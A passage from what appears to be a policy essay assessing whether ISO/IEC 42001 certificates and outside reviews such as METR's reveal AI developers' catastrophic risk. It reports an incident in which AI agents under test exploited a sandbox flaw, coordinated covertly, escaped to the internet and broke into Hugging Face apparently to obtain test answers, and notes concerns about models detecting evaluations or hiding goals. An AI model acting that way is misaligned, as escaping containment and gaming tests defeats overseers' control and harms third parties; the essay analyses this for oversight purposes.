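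In announcing its certification, Anthropic says only that it builds on existing work such as the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing severe risks. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes accredited certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks", which readers might take to include that policy. If Anthropic made the policy part of its certified management system, the auditors should have checked whether the company followed it, but not whether it was strict enough. Otherwise, they may have had no reason to read the policy.

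Google is the most candid, stating that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two certified companies may therefore have quite different safeguards. None of the companies presents its certificate as evidence that it accepts only a low level of risk. Manimbo and Sigman, writing as certifiers, say that a company's own AI policy defines which risks are acceptable.

#### Audits without findings

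Microsoft and AWS also publicise clean results. AWS's first surveillance audit, in November 2025, had no findings. Microsoft 365 Copilot's 2026 audit had no nonconformities or suggestions for improvement, according to Help Net Security. Since the first certification, Microsoft had added models from a second supplier, merged some steps of its responsible AI reviews, and started using AI agents to help with assessments. The lack of any suggestions after so much change may mean that Microsoft managed it very well or that the audit was not very thorough, and the result alone doesn't show which.

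Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls this a surveillance audit, which fits better than Microsoft's term, "recertification". Microsoft 365 Copilot got its three-year certificate in March 2025, so recertification wouldn't normally be due until 2028. The difference matters because a surveillance audit doesn't have to cover the whole management system.

### The July 2026 break-in

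Hickok (2026), an AI policy specialist, gives a timeline of the incident in *못 믿을 AI기업…검증하고 평가받게 하라*. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model in a sandbox supplied by an outside company, Irregular. The sandbox was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The next day an agent exploited a flaw in a tool for downloading software and used the tool as a message board. Other agents joined in, and by 26 May they were giving one another advice and tasks.

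On 4 July the agents used so much computing power that they crashed OpenAI's servers. OpenAI patched the flaw, rebuilt the servers and resumed testing without finding out what had happened. On 8 July the agents set up another message board. They then reached the internet through OpenAI's internal network and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently because it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July.

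On 26 August, OpenAI and outside researchers published their findings on the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). These findings make it possible to compare the incident with OpenAI's certificate.

#### Was it within the certified scope?

OpenAI's public wording doesn't settle this. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the incident happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations, run on research infrastructure and with reduced safeguards.

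OpenAI's certificate may cover a prototype that the company never meant to sell, because the scope lists "models" separately from "products" and testing is part of an AI producer's work. But "consumer and business" may describe the models as well as the products, which would exclude the prototype because it is neither a consumer model nor a business model. This narrower reading seems slightly more natural, but the full scope on the certificate could show that it is wrong.

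Even if the test was in scope, an audit might not have caught the problem. Hugging Face's announcement came 69 days after the first message board, so an annual audit at a random time would have had about a one in five chance (69/365) of falling within that period. The auditors would then have had to notice something that OpenAI's own staff had missed.

They would have had a better chance of finding the weaknesses behind it. Hickok reports that OpenAI had not independently reviewed Irregular's sandbox, and that OpenAI employees told *Time* that models under evaluation ran on separate systems that were unmonitored by default. If OpenAI's procedures required such a review or continuous monitoring, an auditor could have recorded a nonconformity. If the procedures exempted research systems, the auditor would have found it harder to identify a requirement that OpenAI had breached, but could still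 have questioned how OpenAI managed its supplier.

Other developers had the same problem. According to Hickok, Anthropic later found three cases in which its agents had got into outside organisations' real systems during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar case. Both had also used Irregular. Anthropic admitted that neither it nor its evaluation partner had known about the faulty setup. Anthropic had held its certificate for more than a year by then, so certification neither prevented nor revealed these lapses. The tests may have been out of scope, or the auditors may have missed the weakness.

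Hickok argues that self-certification by companies that couldn't protect their own infrastructure is not enough. She wants independent evaluators to check, before AI goes into critical settings, whether suppliers carry out their documented safeguards and whether those safeguards work. A certification audit is meant to do much of the first check, but only for activities inside the boundary that the developer chose.

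#### Did OpenAI have to tell its certification body?

A client must report anything that may affect its ability to keep meeting the standard, though the examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 don't include security incidents. If OpenAI's research systems were in scope, the fact that agents operated unnoticed for weeks would be a good reason to doubt its controls, and OpenAI should probably have reported it.

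Even if the research systems were out of scope, OpenAI may have had something to report. The listed examples of what to report include major changes to the processes of a certified management system, whatever prompted them. OpenAI engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures.

In describing its investigation, OpenAI also names two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but no certification body. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three researchers from these organisations, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying why the agents had behaved as they did (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They did not audit OpenAI's management system. OpenAI may have informed its certification body privately, since such communications are normally confidential.

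#### Has the certificate changed since?

OpenAI's public documents show no review, suspension or change of scope. Its security page still displayed an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge in October 2026, and in November its trust portal had no notice that any certificate had been suspended or withdrawn. The portal is weak evidence, though, because it doesn't list ISO/IEC 42001.

The product compliance table, which leaves out the standard, is dated 28 July 2026, 12 days after Hugging Face's announcement. The omission doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had quietly dropped its certificate. The table is marked version 1.0, so there may have been no earlier version that included the standard, and the badge was still on the security page more than two months later.

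An outsider can't ask OpenAI's certification body, because OpenAI doesn't name it. Schellman, which certifies Anthropic and AWS, lists suspensions in its public directory but keeps complaints about clients private unless a court requires otherwise, according to its *ISO Business Policy*. If OpenAI's certification body has a similar policy, it could have received a complaint about the July break-in, investigated it and left the certificate in place without any public record.

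## Can a certificate show how likely an AI catastrophe is?

A certificate can't show how likely an AI catastrophe is, even if its scope covers every model the developer trains. At most, it is evidence that the developer has a working process for comparing its own estimate of the risk with its own limit. To conclude that the risk is low, a reader also has to know that the limit is strict and the estimate is accurate, and the certificate gives no information about either. It may still be weak evidence that the developer is more careful than its rivals.

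### The true risk, the estimate and the threshold

The argument involves three quantities:

- **R** is the true yearly chance that a developer's AI causes a catastrophe. Nobody knows it.
- **E** is the developer's estimate of R.
- **T** is the developer's acceptance threshold, expressed as a yearly chance.

An auditor can find E and T in the developer's documents and check that somebody compared them. R affects the audit only through E.

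Suppose the true risk is *k* times the estimate. If the developer accepts the risk because the estimate is no higher than its threshold, T, the true risk could be as high as *k* × T.

| Threshold (T) | How many times too low the estimate is (*k*) | Highest true risk the developer could be accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 (accurate) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
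| 1 in 100 | 1 (accurate) | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 |

Developer A's limit would allow a 1 in 100 risk even if the developer's estimates were perfect. Developer B's limit is strict, but it protects the public only if Developer B's estimates are good. A reader who has only the certificate doesn't know T or *k*, so the true risk could be almost anything.

### How much should a certificate change a reader's mind?

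How informative a certificate is depends on how much less often dangerous developers get one than safe developers do. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 100 developers are high-risk and that all 100 apply for a certificate. Auditors check each developer against the limit it set for itself, and 95% of the low-risk developers and 90% of the high-risk ones pass. Of the 94 certified developers, 18 are high-risk. Learning that a developer is certified therefore lowers the chance that it is high-risk only slightly, from 20% to about 19%.

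Now suppose auditors apply a strict limit set by someone else, and 90% of low-risk developers pass but only 20% of high-risk ones do. Then 4 of the 76 certified developers are high-risk, or about 5%.

| | Developers set their own limits | Somebody else sets a strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk developers certified | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| High-risk developers certified | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
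| Chance that a certified developer is high-risk | 18/94 ≈ 19% | 4/76 ≈ 5% |
| Chance that an uncertified developer is high-risk | 2/6 ≈ 33% | 16/24 ≈ 67% |

When developers set their own limits, failing to get a certificate is more informative than getting one, but only because every developer in the example applies. If half of each group never applied, 11 of the 53 uncertified developers would be high-risk, or about 21%, and a reader could infer very little from the lack of a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, so the case in which some developers never apply is closer to reality.

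The 5% figure also depends on honest estimates. If optimistic assumptions allowed 60% of high-risk developers to meet the strict limit, instead of 20%, the chance that a certified developer was high-risk would be about 14% (12/84).

Even 5% may be too high when the harm is a catastrophe. If each high-risk developer had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the four that still got certificates would together have about a 4% chance (1 − 0.99⁴).

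### Why a clean record can't supply the estimate

An AI developer can't infer much about how likely a catastrophe is from never having caused one, just as an oil company learns almost nothing about rare explosions from its own record. A short calculation shows the most the developer can infer.

Suppose every system has the same yearly chance of catastrophe, *p*. One system running for one year is a system-year. The chance of getting through *n* system-years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that would give this outcome a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

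To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000 a year, developers would need about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe. The table assumes that 50 comparable systems are running at any time.

| Yearly risk to rule out | Clean system-years needed | Time needed with 50 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 years |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 years |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600 years |
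| Above 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 60,000 years |

Developer A's limit is the only one in the table that experience could support within a decade. The stricter the limit, the more the developer has to rely on something other than its record.

Six years is also too optimistic because it assumes the systems are comparable. Developers keep replacing their models, and a clean year with an old model is weak evidence about a new one that can do more and has different users. If the count restarts with each generation of models, it may never reach 300.

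The bound isn't an estimate of the risk either. After 50 clean system-years it is about 6%, which is compatible with a true risk of 5% or of 1 in a billion. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the record would look clean however high the risk was, because nobody would be left to look at it afterwards.

### Estimates without accidents

Other dangerous industries developed their safety practices partly by learning from accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give several reasons this may not work for the most capable AI. Some harms could be global or irreversible, AI may gain dangerous abilities before adequate safeguards exist, and an AI system might hide its abilities from testers. The study comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI developers manage risk.

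The alternative is to estimate the risk from scenarios. In an invented example, Developer A considers an attack with an engineered disease and multiplies four yearly probabilities:

- a capable group tries to use its AI for an attack: 0.2
- the AI gives the group help that it couldn't have got elsewhere: 0.1
- the safeguards fail to stop this: 0.25
- the attack then succeeds: 0.2

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 a year. The risk would be about 1 in 12 (0.081) if each probability were really three times higher, and about 1 in 81,000 if each were three times lower. It is easy to be wrong by a factor of three about any one of them, and errors in the same direction multiply. The errors won't always go the same way, but a team under pressure to release a product could easily be too optimistic about all four.

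A developer can test some of these steps. For example, it can run a human uplift trial to learn whether its AI gives attackers useful help. This is a controlled experiment that compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for one, with and without the AI. But in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that none of the nine companies it graded ran such trials on the flagship models it examined. It also found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. It is even harder to test whether a capable group will try to use the AI for an attack, and any estimate of that probability is bound to be largely a guess.

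The estimate also leaves out every scenario that nobody thought of. Stelling and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, which are published policies on which severe risks the developers will manage and how. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and they tended to concentrate on set categories such as weapons and hacking. An auditor can check the arithmetic in each scenario a developer lists, but will find it much harder to notice a missing scenario.

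#### Can a better scoring method help?

In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic way to score AI risks. They sorted more than 1,200 recorded incidents into 29 groups of technical weaknesses. A user of their method scores each weakness by its likelihood and impact, adjusts the score for factors such as where the AI will run and which safeguards exist, and then runs simulations to see how much the result could vary. Muhammad and colleagues argue that fixed scores underestimate the chance of catastrophic failure, because AI systems and their surroundings change. They also criticise ISO/IEC 42001 for not classifying technical failures or giving users anything to score.

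A shared method like this could make two developers' assessments easier to compare. It would probably also help an auditor who suspected that an assessment couldn't produce consistent results. But the method is based on past incidents, including privacy violations and attacks on AI models, and a simulation based on these can't reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe unlike any of them. The method also produces a composite score, and there is no obvious way to convert that into a yearly probability and compare it with a limit of 1 in 100.

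#### Thresholds without numbers

Both developers in the example state their thresholds as numbers, which most real developers don't do in public. Stelling and colleagues rated the twelve on how well they define their risk tolerance, which is roughly T, and all of them scored below 25%. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and give no measurable conditions for them.

ISO/IEC 42001 allows this. If a developer's criteria say that it will accept a "remote" risk of catastrophe, and its experts rate the risk as remote, the developer has compared E with T. But one expert may use "remote" to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance and another a 1 in 10 million chance. A certificate based on that comparison would be even harder to interpret than Developer A's, because readers wouldn't know how much risk the developer accepts even if it published its threshold.

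Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders find an implicit tolerance hard to scrutinise. An explicit tolerance also makes it obvious when the developer loosens its standards. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A developer that matched the best of the twelve developers on every criterion would score 75% for risk governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. One explanation they offer is that developers can copy governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing these risks are still being worked out.

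### What the annexes of ISO/IEC 42001 contain

The standard could make catastrophic risk harder to overlook by naming it. The annexes in the Bureau of Indian Standards text don't mention catastrophes, tests for dangerous capabilities or loss of control over AI, although several passages come close to doing so.

| Concern | Nearest passages in the annexes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mass deaths | Annex B mentions malfunctions that can kill or injure people, with self-driving cars as an example. Annex C lists safety, including danger to human life, as a possible objective. | Any distinction between one death and a million |
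| Misuse for weapons or hacking | Annex B asks how people could misuse an AI system to harm society. Its examples include election interference and denying people loans. | Tests of whether the AI could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network |
| Loss of control | Annex B suggests human reviewers who can override the AI's decisions, and lists "controllability" as something to consider in development. Annex C lists the level of automation as a source of risk. | AI systems that evade monitoring, deceive testers or resist correction |
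| Theft of a dangerous model | Annex B lists "model stealing" among security threats. | How strong the protection should be |

These omissions are understandable, because the standard also has to suit organisations such as a recruitment agency that uses AI to sort applications. Annex C states that its lists aren't exhaustive and leaves the organisation to decide which objectives and sources of risk are relevant. A developer of the most capable AI can therefore add catastrophic risk to its management system, and the duty to assess consequences for societies gives an auditor a reason to ask about it. But an auditor who uses the annexes as a checklist could finish the audit without raising the subject.

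One control in Annex A requires the organisation to decide in which phases of an AI system's life to record event logs, "but at the minimum when the AI system is in use". A developer could therefore adopt the control and leave logging off during tests, unless the auditor counted a test as use. That would have been a serious gap in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. However, Clause 6.1.4 requires a process for assessing the consequences of developing AI as well as using it, so a thorough assessment would consider what a model might do during testing.

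Dhiman concludes that ISO/IEC 42001's general controls only partly cover general-purpose AI and agents that act on their own. He finds the same weakness in the American guidance and the European law he compares it with, so adding either to the audit wouldn't necessarily close the gap.

### The best case for a certificate

A certificate can still be informative if preparing for the audit makes a developer safer, or if careless developers fail the audit. To pass, a developer needs impact assessments, assigned responsibilities and records of its decisions, all of which matter for catastrophic risk. When a nonconformity occurs, the developer must also check for similar ones elsewhere.

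Annex A also includes a process for staff to report concerns. The guidance in Annex B recommends letting them report anonymously or confidentially, with protection from reprisals. An engineer who discovers that a safeguard doesn't work may be the only person able to warn anybody, so this could be one of the most valuable controls in the standard.

A developer that can't find last year's risk assessment or say who is responsible for preventing model theft would have trouble with the audit, and it probably manages other risks badly too. If such problems meant that only 60% of high-risk developers passed, compared with 95% of low-risk developers, a certificate would lower the chance that a developer was high-risk from 20% to about 14% (12/88). That is a real improvement on 19%, and it doesn't require anyone to set an outside limit.

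A careful developer can still be dangerous if its AI is highly capable. A company that trains the most capable models may have an excellent compliance department, while a disorganised start-up with a simple chatbot may be incapable of causing a catastrophe. If that pattern is common, high-risk developers could be more likely than low-risk ones to hold certificates. If 20% of developers were high-risk, and 95% of those held certificates compared with 70% of low-risk developers, learning that a developer was certified would raise the probability that it was high-risk from 20% to about 25% (19/75). A certificate is more useful for comparing developers with similarly capable AI, because they pose similar dangers if they are careless.

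### How independent graders rate certified developers

Independent grades are a rough test of whether certified developers are more careful. The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine AI companies in six areas, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 certification isn't one of its 37 indicators, so a certificate didn't directly raise a company's grade.

In the table, the scores run from 0 to 4.3, and "existential safety" covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI.

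| Company | Announced certificate | Overall grade (score) | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | Uncertain | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
| Z.ai | Uncertain | D− (0.88) | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Uncertain | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
| xAI | Uncertain | F (0.65) | D | F |
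| DeepSeek | Uncertain | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Uncertain | F (0.33) | F | F |

The three companies with announced certificates rank highest, with an average score of 2.32, compared with 0.75 for the other six. One would expect this if certification screened out careless developers.

Other explanations are possible, though. The institute relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies say about themselves, so a company that publishes more has a better chance of a good grade. Large corporate customers ask their suppliers for both documents and certificates. A company that sells to them may therefore publish more and get certified for the same commercial reason, without being any less likely to cause a catastrophe. Nine companies are too few to tell which explanation is right, particularly since some of the six may have certificates.

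The result also depends on what counts as good enough. If the test is to avoid failing overall, all three companies with announced certificates pass and three of the other six fail, so the certificate looks quite informative. If the test is a C in existential safety, all nine fail and the certificate doesn't distinguish between them. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" in this area, and ranked them above the others for their research and support for outside researchers. A certificate may therefore help a reader pick the better companies from this list, but even those do badly on existential safety.

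OpenAI's result is a reason not to rely too much on the grades. The institute ranked it first for risk assessment, partly because it tested for a broader range of dangers and used various outside testers. The break-in at Hugging Face came a few weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The institute had noticed that OpenAI's external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, which is a related weakness.

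#### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI's ratings are narrower because they cover only what companies write in their safety frameworks. The percentages are scores for those frameworks, not probabilities of safety. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained that, in an earlier round of ratings, 0% on a criterion meant that the framework didn't mention it, and 100% meant that the company had taken exemplary measures.

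In the December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score of the twelve, 34%, against a median of 18%. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, so the ranking may have changed. Anthropic had been certified for most of that year. Its score is consistent with certified developers being more careful than average, but an auditor had certified a company whose public framework lacked much of what the researchers expected from a dangerous industry.

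The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their AI approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A threshold that depends on competitors' actions is difficult for outsiders to use, because T could rise during the three years of a certificate even if neither the AI nor its estimated risk had changed.

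As with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, it isn't clear whether Google DeepMind's safety framework is part of a certified management system. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, but the Future of Life Institute found no internal or external audit mechanism for the framework. Google may carry out internal audits without publicising them, or the framework may be outside the certified system.

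## Who could judge whether an AI developer's risk criteria are adequate?

At present, nobody is fully equipped to judge whether an AI developer's risk criteria are adequate. Specialist reviewers understand the technology and have begun to get extensive access to developers' records, but they can't overrule a developer. Public authorities in the EU can, but they have fewer experts and no agreed risk limit to apply.

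An outsider judging Developer A's limit of 1 in 100 a year needs technical competence, access to the evidence, independence from the developer, and the authority to set a limit or reject the developer's. Three kinds of outsider might be able to judge it.

| | Reviewers who check compliance with the developer's own framework | Reviewers who may also criticise it | Public authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
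| Authority | None | None, but they can publish criticism | Considerable in the EU, little in California and New York |
| Competence | Depends on the firm | Usually high | Limited, though they can hire experts |
| Access | Whatever the developer allows | Sometimes deep, but the developer can withdraw it | Backed by law |
| Independence | The developer chooses and pays them | They depend on the developer's goodwill | No commercial tie, but exposed to political pressure |

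### Checking a developer against its own framework

Many developers of the most capable AI publish safety frameworks, but outsiders often can't tell whether the developers follow them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers hire an independent party to check. The paper distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which it doesn't propose and which would examine whether the framework, and the way the developer applies it, are good enough for the risks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

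Developer A would pass a compliance review as easily as it passes an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, if it keeps to its limit of 1 in 100. But a reader would have less doubt than with the audit about whether the reviewer looked at catastrophic risks, because safety frameworks are mostly about those. The reader could also look up what the framework says, because it is public.

#### Turning promises into something a reviewer can check

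Many promises in safety frameworks are too vague to check directly. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the developer, or a firm it hires, translate each promise into a list of controls before the review. In their example, the developer wants to keep a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release. The list has five yes-or-no items, including naming two staff members as monitors and reviewing possible threats every quarter. A developer could have all five controls in place and still have an inaccurate safety case.

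Whoever writes the list also decides how demanding a vague promise is in practice. If Developer A's framework promised only to keep the risk "low", and its staff interpreted that as 1 in 100 a year, the reviewer would check compliance against that figure. A reviewer who is given no figure may have to report that compliance is impossible to determine, which would at least warn readers that the promise means very little.

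#### Who would do it, and what would follow

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm. The four largest accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but know little about the most capable AI. Firms that test AI models have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The obvious answer is to combine the two, for example by having an accounting firm subcontract work to a testing firm.

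The developer decides how much access reviewers get, which can range from reading organisation charts and board minutes to interviewing staff, inspecting system logs and running their own tests. Developers have some reason to be careful about granting access, since one study found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. But a reviewer who sees only the charts can confirm little more than that somebody is responsible for the risk limit.

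The developer also decides what happens if it fails the review. In the least ambitious version that the proposal describes as workable, the developer announces that a review took place but doesn't delay any releases because of the findings. In a more ambitious version, it commits in advance not to take certain actions until it complies in key areas. Only the second version gives the reviewer any influence over what the developer does, and even then the developer has chosen the actions and the key areas.

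### Reviewers who may question the framework

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a broader kind of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. They think auditors should be able to define criteria themselves instead of only confirming the methods a developer has selected. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers.

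An auditor who was free to compare developers with industry best practice could report that Developer A's risk limit is 10,000 times looser than Developer B's. ISO/IEC 42001 has no clause under which an auditor could report this. But best practice is a useful benchmark only if at least one developer is strict. Stelling and colleagues found that developers define their risk tolerance poorly, so an auditor would have few good examples to cite. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs a meaningful set of standards and can't replace regulation.

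#### Four levels of assurance

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in the findings. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One AI system, and limited internal information about it | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
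| AAL-2 | Months | Several systems, internal decisions, samples of logs, and staff in different departments | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

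Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of highly capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

A higher assurance level makes an audit's findings more reliable but doesn't make the criteria stricter. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that Developer A keeps its estimated risk below 1 in 100, that it has no secret models and that nobody has altered the records. Readers could then trust Developer A's account of how much risk it accepts.

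The levels are more useful against another weakness of certificates, which is that an auditor can examine a well-behaved product and miss a riskier research model elsewhere in the company. The proposal calls this "portfolio blindness" and recommends that audits consider the whole organisation, including models that only staff use. Such an audit would have had to consider the research environment from which OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026. The proposal also recommends that findings lapse when the facts behind them change, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally runs for three years.

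### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests highly capable AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's published arguments that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues count the first of these reviews, from October 2025, among the first AAL-1 audits. The reviews are the best available evidence of what a critical outside reviewer can achieve without legal power.

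In that first review, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the AI itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with METR and with an internal review, though not with every concern. It also said it saw many ways to improve the report and its safeguards.

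#### What the reviewers saw

For its next review, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR received the full sabotage report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that four of the removed passages were labelled as intellectual property. METR thought publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk.

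Access has varied since then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. But *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in mid-October Anthropic announced it had given six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and office space. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit team that visits for a couple of weeks is unlikely to get comparable access.

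#### What they disputed

METR has generally accepted Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the evidence for them. In its sabotage review, it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better than usual. It was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals. METR (2026) added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

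A review in May 2026 was more critical. It concerned the risk that AI might automate research and development, including research on AI itself, so that progress becomes too fast for people to control. Anthropic had assessed this risk mainly by asking 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

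METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that somebody who answered "Unlikely" might have meant any probability from 0% to 50%. Even 16 such answers, all sincere, therefore couldn't show that the chance was below 1 in 100, let alone 1 in 1,000,000. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%. It also objected that the survey's title and wording might encourage reassuring answers, and that Anthropic had followed up with the five people whose first answers suggested a higher chance.

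METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of its own tests and the lack of credible reports of the model automating a risky field of research. METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. An auditor who checked only that Anthropic had done the survey and recorded the answers would have missed the problem.

METR also disputed the criterion itself. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate the work. METR replied that AI could speed up research dangerously before it reached that point, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction. This objection is about whether the criterion is adequate, because it would apply even if Anthropic had measured the model against that criterion perfectly.

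#### What changed

Some changes were small. METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement that nobody thought the model met the threshold, because one of the 16 employees had never directly answered the survey's main question. On other points, Anthropic gave METR further information in private, and METR withdrew an objection or treated it as less serious. The public can't fully assess those exchanges because the information isn't in Anthropic's report.

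The criterion for automated research has changed too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for this risk and for new biological and chemical weapons. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy since July 2026 sets the threshold for automated research at twice the best sustained rate of progress in AI capabilities before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than, say, more computing power. This criterion covers the partial automation that METR had worried about, though the order of events doesn't prove that METR's criticism led to it.

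#### A dispute about whether a threshold had been crossed

The new threshold soon caused a disagreement. The public version of Anthropic's August report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

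A speed-up of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold, a tiny margin for something so hard to measure. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't worked on the assessment, concluded in a personal capacity that Anthropic had crossed it by the time she wrote. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

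An outsider was able to challenge Anthropic here because the threshold was public and numerical. METR's conclusions about catastrophe are harder to use this way because nobody can compare "very low but not negligible" with Developer A's or Developer B's limit.

#### How independent is METR?

Anthropic had the right to veto the reviews that METR published in May and on 20 October 2026, but it blocked neither and removed nothing from them. For METR's November work, Anthropic could only remove confidential information, and METR could disclose any such removal. The change matters because when a developer can block reviews, readers don't know whether it has blocked critical ones, or how many.

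Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable, particularly if faster progress is itself the danger, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement, much as it has to trust a certification body's.

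In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that trust in METR as an outside reviewer is misplaced. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would probably have to withdraw from the audit. He also objects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares embedded reviewers to the supervisors regulators place in banks, because Anthropic can revoke METR's access but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

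The objection about authority is hard to answer. The objection about independence is also fair, but METR's record is some evidence against it. METR has said publicly that one of Anthropic's arguments was inadequate and that Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold, and a reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have said either.

### What public authorities can require

Unlike METR, a public authority can have a legal right to information and the power to impose consequences. Whether it can reject lax risk criteria depends on what the law requires of developers.

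#### The EU's code of practice

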